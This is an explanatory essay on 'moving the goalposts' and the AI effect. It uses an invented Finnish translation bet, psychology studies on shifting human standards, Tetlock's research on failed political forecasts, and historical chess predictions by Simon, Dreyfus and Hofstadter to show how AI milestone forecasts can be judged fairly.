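# Moving Goalposts and the AI Effect: Judging Whether an AI Milestone Was Met

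## What it means to move the goalposts on an AI milestone

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after the result has come in. This accusation comes up often in artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, companies and critics have predicted for decades what machines will or will not be able to do, but few of the abilities in question (translating, reasoning, understanding) have a measure that everyone accepts. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree on whether a prediction came true.

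The standard can move in either direction after the event. Tightening raises it so that a pass no longer counts, and loosening lowers or narrows it so that a miss counts as a pass.

To illustrate both, suppose that in 2026 an optimist about machine translation writes that by 31 December 2030 an AI system will translate 100 randomly drawn Finnish newspaper articles into English, and a panel of professional translators will find no serious error in at least 90 of them. A sceptic bets against it.

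The milestone is the capability that the optimist predicts, here competent translation from Finnish by the end of 2030. The criterion is the stated condition that decides whether AI has reached the milestone, here translating 90 out of 100 articles without a serious error. The articles are a proxy, a test that stands in for a broader ability that is hard to measure directly, since nobody can check a machine on every Finnish text. The resolution is the formal decision that the forecast came out yes or no, which two friends with a bet might leave to a third person.

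Suppose the panel passes 94 articles. The forecast resolves yes, but the sceptic replies that newspaper prose is formulaic and that a machine can translate only when it can handle poetry. Nobody mentioned poetry in 2026, so this is tightening. Suppose instead that the panel passes 71. The forecast resolves no, but the optimist points out that English readers could follow the gist of 96 articles and says that machine translation has arrived on schedule. This is loosening. The optimist could also loosen the criterion by counting only the sports reports, where the machine did well, or by treating a pass in 2032 as near enough to 2030.

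The sceptic may well be right about poetry, and people can learn from a result that their proxy was a poor one. An honest sceptic would concede the bet, say that newspaper articles turned out to be a weaker test of translation than expected, and make a new forecast about poems. It is wrong to use the new opinion to change how the old forecast is resolved.

### The AI effect

The sceptic's reply has a long history. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Its best-known statement is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." People attribute it to Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early text editors at the research centre Xerox PARC. Tesler corrected the wording in his *CV*, where he recalled saying in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

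The popular version describes which technologies people call "AI", while Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. His evidence for the wording is his memory of a remark, and the earliest citation he lists is Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

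The other source is Pamela McCorduck, whose *Machines Who Think* drew on interviews with many of the founders of AI. Writers usually credit her with saying that every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, "there was chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'." The quotation appears without her name in Daring Fireball's blog post *The AI Effect* (2016).

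McCorduck's observation about the chorus of critics probably dates from 1979, though some accounts date it to 2004, the year of the book's second edition. A review of that edition, *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004), described it as the old text without changes plus an afterword, and references place the observation on page 204, well inside the old text. Her phrase "odd paradox" most likely first appeared in the 2004 afterword, because it is on page 423 and the 1979 edition had only 375 pages. Both dates are inferred from page numbers, which can shift between editions.

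Once an AI program works well enough to be useful, another field or industry absorbs it, and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. *Defining AI*, part of the 2016 report of AI100, a long-term study based at Stanford University, uses "AI effect" and "odd paradox" for the same pattern, in which AI brings a new technology into common use, people grow accustomed to it, and they stop thinking of it as AI.

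That pattern can come from habit alone. A person may stop thinking of voice dictation as AI without changing their view of what intelligence is. Tesler's version matters more for judging a forecast, especially when the forecast uses a word such as "think" or "understand". The Finnish sceptic cannot use the AI effect to reinterpret the number 90. But a sceptic who had predicted that no machine would ever "really understand" Finnish could decide after each success that real understanding was something else.

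### Why solved tasks drop out of AI

Tesler traced the effect to human pride. The cognitive scientist Hofstadter has similarly argued that people downgrade a task to a mechanical skill when machines master it, to keep humanity distinct, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from late 2025.

In *AI Evaluation* (2016), José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, explained why people move the goalposts without appealing to human pride. He began with definitions by two founders of the field. John McCarthy defined AI as making intelligent machines, while Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Most research follows Minsky's definition, so researchers check whether a machine does a task well and seldom test for intelligence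 itself.

The problem with Minsky's "if" is that a task may require intelligence of a human but not of a machine. Engineers can build so much knowledge about one task into a system that it performs the task more predictably than a person, yet can do nothing else. According to Hernández-Orallo, people often stop regarding a task as an AI problem because a machine has solved it "without full-fledged intelligence". He even suggests that tests on such tasks measure the researchers more than the system, citing the team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

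If pride is the cause, we would expect people to reclassify a task whatever method the machine used, but if Hernández-Orallo is right, they would do so mainly when the method was specific to the task. He limited his explanation, and thought it unfair to deny that some systems, especially those that learn, show some intelligent behaviour. His argument fits a chess program better than a current language model, which translates, writes software and answers science questions without a separate design for each. A critic who dismisses such a model's success as a trick has to explain what the trick is.

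Even where the explanation is correct, it shows only that the task was a poor proxy for intelligence. It doesn't settle whether a machine did what somebody said it would not do.

### Darwiche's case that AI lowered its own bar

Complaints about moving goalposts in AI mostly concern critics who raise the standard. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche (2017) made the opposite complaint about his own field. He gave three reasons why AI had suddenly seemed to succeed in the 2010s. Researchers had become better at fitting functions to data, thanks to more data, faster computers and improved statistical methods. They had found a class of practical problems for which such functions were simple enough to work. They had also changed how they measured success, which he thought went largely unnoticed, especially by younger researchers.

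Machine translation was his main example. Early researchers had intelligence work in mind, where a wrong translation could set off a political crisis, so they measured how far a system fell short of 100% accuracy. They compared it with human translators, for instance by turning an English sentence into Russian and back. By 2017 nearly all machine translation served readers of the web, and success was measured by how far a system rose above 0%. Someone who can't read French is glad of any version that conveys what a French page is about, which researchers call gist translation. A system that gets 60 sentences in 100 right is 40 points below the old standard's target but 60 points above the new standard's starting point.

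He found the same shift elsewhere. A telephone system can pass callers it doesn't understand to a human operator, so it can be useful even if it falls well short of what AI researchers once meant by speech recognition. Users don't much mind if an image search for cats returns a dog.

Darwiche supported the comparison with description and gave no accuracy scores for either period. His verdict that translation systems would "fail miserably" on the early tests applied to the systems of 2017 and is not evidence about those of 2026. If later systems met the old standard, that would not show that the field had met it in 2017.

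He considered the change "enabling and positive" because it showed that machines can imitate some cognitive tasks reasonably well without anyone first having to understand those tasks. In his view, the harm comes when people confuse the commercial success with the original ambition. A company can sell gist translation as gist translation without moving the goalposts, but citing the same product as proof that the early researchers' prediction came true loosens the standard, because the product does not do what they predicted.

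Darwiche describes a field that made success easier, while Hernández-Orallo describes a public that keeps discounting successes. Both accounts depend on the difference between doing a useful task and having the ability that people once thought the task required. Researchers can claim the ability when a system has only done the task, and critics can deny that it did the task because it lacks the ability.

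### The parts of a standard that can move

Hernández-Orallo also set out how evaluators turn many results into one score, and his notation helps to locate a change of standard. Let M be a set of tasks, p(μ) the weight that the evaluator gives to task μ, and R(π, μ) the performance of system π on that task. The system may not perform identically each time, so the evaluator takes the expected value, E. The average score is then

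$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

An evaluator can also report the lowest expected performance on any task in M (the worst case) or the highest (the best case).

If each Finnish article scores 1 when the panel passes it and 0 when it does not, and all articles count equally, the average is 0.94 with 94 passes and 0.71 with 71. The worst case is 0 and the best case is 1 for both results. If the optimist had written only that "AI will be able to translate Finnish newspaper articles", then on a strict reading, the most demanding that the words allow, this could mean every article, and the forecast would fail on both results. On a lenient reading, the least demanding, it could mean some article, and the forecast would succeed on both. Only the average and the pass mark of 90 separate the two results.

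The formula also shows what each party changed. The sceptic who brought in poetry replaced M, the set of tasks. The optimist who settled for the gist replaced R, the measure of performance, the change Darwiche described in translation research. Counting only the sports reports sets the weight p of every other article to zero. Cutting the pass mark from 90 to 70 lowers the required score without changing the formula.

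Hernández-Orallo warned that research teams often choose the problems on which they test their own method, and that the choice can be so biased that the average they report is really a best case. The test then becomes easier even though the wording of the criterion stays the same.

### Who gains

Tightening a milestone's criteria protects people who said machines could not do something, and loosening them protects people who said machines soon would. They may have money on a bet, but more often their reputation for judgement is at stake. Because of the AI effect, AI researchers lose credit for problems they solved.

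Commercial interests are harder to guess from a company's predictions. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019. Their partnership came to depend on when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a human. Scientific American reported that, under terms the companies revised on 28 October 2025, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology, with the right to use it first in products, until OpenAI declared AGI. An expert panel would have to verify the declaration, and Microsoft would have rights to later models through 2032.

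Those terms gave OpenAI a commercial reason to announce the milestone and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, whatever either had forecast. So a company long optimistic about AI could profit from a strict standard. The panel takes the decision away from OpenAI, which would benefit from a declaration, but the panel's members still have to agree on what would count as meeting the milestone.

Knowing that someone has a motive to move the goalposts helps a judge decide what to check, but it doesn't settle whether they moved them. Someone with a stake in the outcome can be right that a test was bad, and even a neutral observer can misremember a forecast.

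### The order of the judge's work

A judge does best to begin with the forecast's original wording, date and criterion. Many accusations of moving the goalposts fail because no such forecast exists. The Scientific American article opens with a friend of its author who supposed that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. Perhaps they would have, but they never stated a criterion, so there is no forecast to judge.

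Once the judge has the wording, they compare the test the machine took with the test the forecaster named. In the Finnish case, the judge asks whether the 100 articles were drawn at random or chosen by the system's maker, and whether the panel checked for serious errors or only for readable English.

The judge looks for changes to the standard next, after establishing the original standard and the actual test, because seeing a change requires knowing both. Some changes are fair. If the system's training data turned out to contain the same articles with their English translations, the sceptic could reasonably ask for a test on new articles, but asking for poetry would still be unfair.

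The judge then checks any claim of success the forecaster has made. An optimist who counts a gist as a translation may be sincere, so the judge should rely on the panel's count rather than the optimist's summary of it.

Scoring comes last because a judge who scores first, relying on what the optimist and the sceptic now say they meant, can wrongly record 71 articles as a success or 94 as a failure. That error will affect every later calculation of either person's record.

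## How people's standards shift when machines improve

Tesler and McCorduck based their remarks about the AI effect on years of hearing people talk about machines. Psychologists and pollsters have since collected data on it. Their experiments suggest that news about AI can change what people value in humans and in art, but the researchers did not ask anyone to judge a forecast. The closest evidence on forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied how political experts reacted when their predictions failed.

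### Which technologies people call AI

The simplest way to look for the AI effect is to ask people what they count as AI. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) reports a poll of 1,527 American adults by the research firm XandY. Only 31% regarded navigation apps as AI, 38% translation tools, and 39% spelling and grammar checkers, compared with 61% for chatbots, 60% for virtual assistants, and 58% for humanoid robots that can hold a conversation. The paper concludes that translation and navigation had become so ordinary that many people no longer thought of them as AI.

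XandY asked its poll questions only once, in November 2023, so the results can't support the words "no longer". If 60% of Americans had called navigation apps AI in 2005, a fall to 31% would be good evidence for the AI effect. But the figure may always have been about 31%, in which case most people never thought of the apps as AI.

The robot results don't fit well either with the paper's explanation that people withdraw the label as a technology becomes familiar. Few Americans had ever met a talking humanoid robot, so these robots should have scored far above chatbots. They scored three points lower, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure.

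### Santoro and Monin's experiments

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, ran experiments that compared people who had read about AI with people who had not. They became interested in the subject when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was beating the world's best players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people who discussed such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do.

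Santoro and Monin based their explanation on social identity theory, which holds that people define their group by contrast with other groups. Humans used to contrast themselves with animals by pointing to language and reason. If AI is the new rival group, they reasoned, people might redefine humanity by whatever AI lacks.

A 2023 paper reported five studies with 5,111 participants in total. In the first, the researchers sorted 20 human attributes into ten that humans share with AI (including using logic, using language and remembering things) and ten that are distinctive of humans (including having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love). About 200 people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, so the ratings broadly matched the researchers' sorting.

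In the second study, the main test, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

The third study tested whether the result came instead from thinking of any non-human thing in human terms. The fourth tested whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. The fifth replaced the article with only a mention of progress in AI. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive attributes gained importance every time.

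Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would downgrade the attributes humans share with it, but this did not happen. Those readers rated logic, for example, as no less essential to being human. This result does not fit the popular account of the AI effect, in which critics dismiss whatever a machine has just learned to do.

A machine's share of the total can fall even if nobody dismisses the attributes it has. As an invented example, suppose someone rates all 20 attributes at 5 out of 10, for a total of 100. A machine with only the ten shared attributes covers 50 of those points. If the person then raises each distinctive attribute to 6 and leaves the rest at 5, the total becomes 110 and the machine's share falls from 50% to about 45%. In Hernández-Orallo's formula, the weights p have changed while the machine's performance R has stayed the same.

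People who tighten a standard in this way still accept that logic matters, but they say a mind also needs beliefs and a sense of humour. The Finnish sceptic likewise accepted the newspaper articles and asked for poetry too. A judge should therefore look for added requirements as well as denials that the old ones mattered.

Simmons gives the direction of the change in ratings but not its size, as does the summary that Santoro and Monin wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. With thousands of participants, researchers can detect a shift too small to change anyone's verdict on a machine. The experiments took place before ChatGPT became widely known, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened by them.

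### Evidence that points the other way

Later work suggests that contact with AI can also make people less insistent on human uniqueness. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own capacity to act and to feel, and how unique these capacities are to humans. According to a summary of the same title by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, the 133 participants answered before and after reading examples of ChatGPT handling difficult questions. Afterwards, they rated their own capacities higher but considered them less uniquely human.

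Both sets of results can be right, because Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, while Jacobs and colleagues asked what only humans have. A person can decide that feeling love is central to human life and also that machines may come to feel it. But if people defended human uniqueness whenever AI threatened it, their ratings of uniqueness should have gone up in the study by Jacobs and colleagues.

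Their study is the weaker of the two. It had far fewer participants, and it compared their answers before and after, so answering the same questions twice could itself have changed the answers. Jacobs reports the finding again in his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, but apparently from the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

The type of machine may matter too. The five studies in *AI-induced dehumanization* found that people can come to see others as less human, closer to how they see machines. When the machines had abilities incompatible with being human, the studies instead found a contrast effect, in which people's views of others moved away from their views of machines. So someone judging a milestone can't assume that every advance in AI makes the public's standards stricter.

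### Criteria for art

The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* examines whether AI changes how people evaluate human work. The researchers compared discussions in Reddit's art forums and critical reviews on the art website Artnet from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, writers gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI, relative to criteria that do. The artist's life story might be a criterion that doesn't apply to AI, and composition one that does.

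These texts can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. ChatGPT produced only text when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and image generators reached the public that same year. The people who post in art forums may also have changed.

The researchers therefore added a preregistered experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data so that they could not pick a convenient comparison afterwards. Some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others evaluated only human-made sculptures. Those who had seen the AI sculpture gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI when they rated the human-made one.

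This matters for any milestone that compares machines with people. If the Finnish panel read the machine's translations first, its members might start marking human translators on wit or personal style, which would change the human benchmark during the test. This is an inference from evidence about sculpture, but a cautious organiser could have a separate panel mark the human translations.

People also judge the AI work itself more harshly. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found in *Defending humankind* that people assigned lower creative value to AI-made art, and that the effect was stronger among those who believe only humans can be creative. Jacobs found in his thesis that people preferred human art more strongly when they chose between a human work and an AI work than when they scored works on a numerical scale. Two honest organisers could therefore get different results from the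 same pictures if they asked the question differently.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

The participants in these experiments had not made forecasts, so they had no standard to abandon. Someone who values humour more after reading about AI may still pay a lost bet when a machine translates 90 articles. A direct test would ask people to write down a criterion, show them a machine that meets it, and ask whether the machine has succeeded.

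Tetlock came closer to this, though he studied politics instead of machines. He asked specialists to forecast political events, sometimes in the form "if A happens, B will follow", and questioned them again when the outcomes were clear. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) examines how much the experts who were wrong defended their beliefs, how well the defences preserved their confidence, and whether the defences were rational.

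Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the method of the larger, almost 20-year project that Tetlock reported in 2005. Experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. They might judge whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. An expert who gave 8 points to "strengthen" before the government lost its position could explain the mistake afterwards, but could hardly claim to have been undecided.

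Most of the mistaken experts barely changed their views. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded, and that they would have been right if it had. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher, and argued that only the leadership of F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela had prevented it.

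Tetlock identified several defences that experts gave for failed forecasts, including that they were almost right, that only their timing was off, and that the conditions of the forecast had not been met. He considered all of these logically defensible and warned against automatically treating them as bias, since a coup, for example, can fail by a narrow margin.

Tetlock nevertheless found signs of bias. Experts who had been more confident were more likely to use a defence. Those who strongly defended a failed forecast tended to keep their confidence, while the others tended to lower it. Defences were also more common among experts who scored high on a questionnaire measuring "need for closure", a preference for simple and settled explanations.

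Experts were also selective about near misses. Some believed that whenever one state grows too powerful, others unite against it, which made Hitler's defeat look inevitable. Tetlock asked his experts whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations. Those committed to the theory tended to resist such suggestions, most often by arguing that the change would have made little difference in the long run. But experts whose own forecasts had failed readily discussed what had almost happened.

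Both sides of an argument about AI can use the same defences. The table below applies them to the Finnish forecast, which has a pass mark of 90 articles and a deadline at the end of 2030.

| Defence | The optimist, after a miss | The sceptic, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Almost right | "The panel passed 88 articles. Two more and I would have won." | "The panel passed 91. Two stricter votes and I would have won." |
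| Only the timing was off | "A machine passed in 2032, so I was just two years early." | "It passed in December 2030, so I was out by a few weeks." |
| Conditions were not met | "I assumed that companies would keep working on small languages, and they stopped." | "I assumed ordinary training data, and a company hired thousands of translators to write more." |

Every statement in the table could be true, but that alone does not change how the forecast resolves. The first defence replaces the pass mark with a vaguer one, and the second replaces the date. Someone who grades his own predictions, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil has, must decide how late a success can still count. The third defence works only if the forecaster stated the condition in advance, in which case the forecast is void and counts for neither side.

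A judge can test the "almost right" defence by applying it to narrow successes as well as near misses. An optimist who wants credit for 88 articles should accept that 91 would have been nearly a failure, and a sceptic who discounts 91 should be equally generous about 88. Giving partial credit for near misses in a forecaster's record is fair if the judge does the same for everyone.

Tetlock's experts forecast politics, where it is often unclear what would have happened otherwise. AI forecasters with a numerical criterion have less room to argue about that.

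### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it, affects people's memory of their own forecasts. After a machine reaches a milestone, a sceptic who gave it a 5% chance may sincerely recall saying that it would get there eventually, and an optimist who gave it 60% may recall being certain.

In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock described political camps that felt vindicated by an event they hadn't foreseen. In the 1980s, American liberals feared that President Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither group expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet almost everyone felt afterwards that they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to transform.

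The people in this example may have misremembered their predictions, or remembered them correctly but reinterpreted them. A judge who interviews a forecaster years later will find it hard to tell which happened, and the forecaster may not know either.

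## Finding out what was forecast: computer chess

Before scoring a forecast, a judge has to find out what the forecaster wrote, when, and about what. Chess is good practice because the main forecasts are decades old and nobody disputes who won the games. Researchers also chose chess as a proxy for machine intelligence from the start. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who organised computer chess tournaments for decades, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) that the pioneers wanted to know how intelligent computers could be, looked for a problem they could use to study that, and "somehow, they backed into chess."

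People made two kinds of claim about chess. A dated claim, such as "a machine will do X by year Y", is wrong if no machine has done X by the end of year Y. A requirement claim, such as "doing X requires general intelligence" (the ability to handle many different kinds of task), has no deadline and is wrong if a machine does X without general intelligence.

### A champion within ten years

The most famous dated claim in AI comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first programs that solved problems by rules of thumb. Simon presented it on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and their co-written text was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years, unless the rules excluded it. They also predicted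 that computers would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Later accounts disagree about the forecast's deadline. A recollection on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page places the forecast in a 1956 inaugural address by the society's president, which would make the deadline 1966. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry on an anonymous website that tracks AI forecasts, counts from publication and puts the deadline in 1968. Counting from the lecture itself gives November 1967. No program was close to champion strength in any of those years, so the error doesn't change the verdict here, but a difference of one year could change it in a closer case.

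Copying can also change a forecast's wording. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post with long extracts from the lecture, ends the psychology forecast at "qualitative statements". Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* quotes the full sentence, which continues "about the characteristics of computer programs". Without those words, any psychological theory written in ordinary prose would count, and the forecast would already have been close to true when Simon spoke.

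The chess forecast contains an exception, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The sensible reading is that this covers only a machine strong enough to win the world championship that the rules keep out. A defender could call the forecast void because chess authorities did not open the championship to machines, but then it could never have failed, however badly computers played. No machine strong enough to win the title existed in November 1967. In January 1968 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an ally of Simon's, still conceded that some people played better than the best program.

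Simon and Newell did defend the lecture, but they defended its claim that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", not its chess deadline. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in 1958 that using such words without defining them was irresponsible. In a reply quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell said that they meant by these words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans." After that, they could no longer say that they had used "think" in some weaker, technical sense.

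Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, defended Simon against the charge that he had written a 1962 article as if his chess forecast had nearly come true. According to Papert, the article described people following written rules to find winning combinations, and four months later Simon and his colleagues openly called the existing chess programs "mediocre". If so, Simon did not mislead anyone about progress, but his forecast still missed its deadline.

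The date was part of Simon's criterion, since he introduced his list as predictions for the next ten years and repeated "within ten years" in each item. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until May 1997, almost 40 years after the lecture. At best, a supporter can say that Simon had the event right and the date wrong, which is one of the defences that Tetlock heard from political experts.

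Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AGIRecord states that a computer took "the world title" that year, but the title was not at stake, and Kasparov kept it until he lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2000. Read strictly, "the world's chess champion" has never been a computer. A lenient judge would accept a machine that beats the champion, and by that standard Simon's forecast was about 30 years too early.

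### What Dreyfus wrote before he lost to a program

Simon's best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the research institute RAND, he reviewed the chess programs of the day and found them poor. He reported that one by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost in 1960 to a ten-year-old novice. He concluded, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that the world championship was only two years away.

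In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Ingram Braun's *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack" (1967) annotated* preserves the game. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves with a single comment, a phrase from Dreyfus's paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". According to Papert, Dreyfus replied indignantly that SIGART had misquoted him, because he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

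Dreyfus was right about that sentence. SIGART had dropped the word "Still" and the mention of the coming championship, both of which tie the remark to 1965. Without them, "can" might mean "will ever be able to". The remark was perhaps too harsh, since a few pages earlier Dreyfus himself had quoted a verdict that a 1957 program had played two "passable amateur games". But that would make it an inaccurate description of the programs of the time, not a failed forecast.

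Papert doubted that Dreyfus's remark about chess programs was a mere statement of fact, and asked whether Dreyfus would have written it had he known that a strong program was about to appear. He probably would not have, but a judge can't score a forecast that someone might have had in mind. Papert's other objection was better. Dreyfus had also written, in a 1967 article, that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer", meaning the digital computer. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would call that a mere fact too if a digital computer behaved intelligently the next day. Dreyfus could not fairly have done so, because a claim about what a kind of computer cannot do covers every program that anyone will ever write for it, while "No chess program can" describes only the programs that exist.

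The 1965 paper applied such a claim to chess. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas:

- simple association, such as word-by-word translation with a dictionary
- everyday activities without fixed rules, such as understanding ordinary language
- simple formal systems, such as noughts and crosses or checkers
- complex formal systems, such as chess and Go

He thought digital computers were suited to simple association and simple formal systems. He considered complex formal systems "amenable to only a small extent" and thought computers could not handle everyday activities at all. He wrote that significant developments in these last two areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example.

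Dreyfus based his argument about chess on how people play. Something about the whole board draws a player's attention to, say, an undefended rook, without the player checking every piece in turn. The player only then works through the possible moves one by one, which Dreyfus called "counting out". He argued that a computer can only count out, and that in chess the possibilities multiply too fast.

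Papert supplied rough numbers, about 30 legal moves in an average chess position against 7 in checkers. If a program looks ahead through six turns, counting both players' turns, it faces

$$30^6 = 729{,}000{,}000 \quad\text{against}\quad 7^6 = 117{,}649$$

sequences of moves. A chess program of the 1960s therefore had to discard most moves without examining them, and it sometimes discarded the good ones. Dreyfus believed that no set of rules for discarding moves could replace a person's sense of the board. Papert replied that the two games differed only in quantity, so a computer a thousand or a million times larger might close the gap, and that Dreyfus had never considered the size of the computer.

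Papert's point proved to be the important one. According to a note that SWI-Prolog, a programming-language project, reproduces on its website, programmers stopped discarding moves in about 1969 and relied on computing power to examine them all, and their programs played better. Dreyfus may have described human chess players accurately, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play as they do.

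The failure of Dreyfus's claim is harder to date, because he gave no deadline and, as Papert complained, no criterion for a "significant" development. A critic could choose Mac Hack's win in 1967, but a defender could say that beating Dreyfus, an amateur player, falls within "a small extent". Nobody could say that about beating Kasparov in 1997, so Dreyfus was wrong by then at the latest.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also conclude that the 1965 paper put a limit on progress. They disregard Dreyfus's later statement that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible, because they think a prediction should be judged as it was written at the time, partly to avoid hindsight bias. They also advise anyone who extracts a testable forecast from a philosophical argument to choose the most reasonable version, without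 exaggerating an opponent's claim or understating a friend's.

Yet they quote Dreyfus as writing that "the boundary may be near", which makes him sound less sure than he was. He concluded that current difficulties suggest "the boundary is near". They also credit him with correctly predicting that decent chess computers were a long way off. Mac Hack appeared within two years, so that is true only if "decent" means well above Mac Hack's level.

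They do have good reason to praise Dreyfus's scepticism. He thought the field's optimism bordered on self-delusion, and the optimists were badly wrong about Simon's ten-year deadline. But he did not quite forecast that the deadline would be missed. He wrote that it was too early to test Simon's claims definitively, and hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare those claims with the results.

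### A program that could beat anyone

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter posed ten questions about AI and labelled his answers speculations. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no, explaining that programs able to beat anyone might well exist but would not be "exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. If invited to play, such a program might say it was bored with chess and suggest talking about poetry.

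This is a requirement claim. Hofstadter gave no year, and he ruled out only a machine champion that could do nothing but play chess. A thinking machine that beat Kasparov and could also discuss poetry would have fit his forecast.

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996. It won the opening game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2, as Comeau recorded in *On the scene with Deep Blue II*, an article from the 1997 rematch. In the month of the first match, Hofstadter told the New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

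He conceded earlier than he had to. A program that had just lost a match 4–2 did not meet his condition of being able to beat anyone, so his forecast was not yet wrong. That changed with the rematch in May 1997, when Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won two games, lost one and drew three. Chess programs later became stronger than every human player, and most of them still only played chess. The forecast is therefore wrong even for a strict judge who would not count one narrow win over one man as being able to beat anyone.

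Hofstadter, whose own book had quoted Tesler's saying, showed the AI effect when he stopped counting chess as a sign of thought once a machine played it well. But he did not move the goalposts, because in saying "I used to think" he admitted that his old claim was wrong.

### What follows when a specialist machine succeeds

Hofstadter's claim is that every machine that can beat anyone at chess has general intelligence. A single machine that can beat anyone at chess but lacks general intelligence is enough to refute it.

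After Deep Blue, someone who had held this view in 1979 had two consistent options, which were to give it up, as Hofstadter did, or to keep it and accept that Deep Blue had general intelligence, which hardly anyone believed. Keeping the view while denying that Deep Blue "really" played chess moves the goalposts, because Hofstadter's question was about beating people, not about playing as they do.

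Press coverage could contradict itself about what a chess win showed. The Independent's *It calculates 1 billion chess moves every second*, published after Kasparov's defeat, called chess "an ideal testing ground" for the claim that people can build machines with genuine intelligence. Its headline described the machine as "still not as bright as you". These statements conflict, because if chess were an ideal test of intelligence, beating Kasparov would have shown that the machine was bright.

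Most people sensibly gave up the test, and an invented example shows why. Suppose someone thinks that a machine with general intelligence would have a 50% chance of beating the world champion, and a machine without it only a 1% chance. They hear of a new machine and think it 10% likely to have general intelligence. Then it beats the champion. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has general intelligence rises to

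$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.85$$

After Deep Blue, the same person learns that a specialised machine with enough computing power can win too, and raises the 1% to 50%. The calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.10$$

They now learn nothing from the win, because it leaves the probability unchanged. They are right to treat the next chess victory differently from how they would have treated the first.

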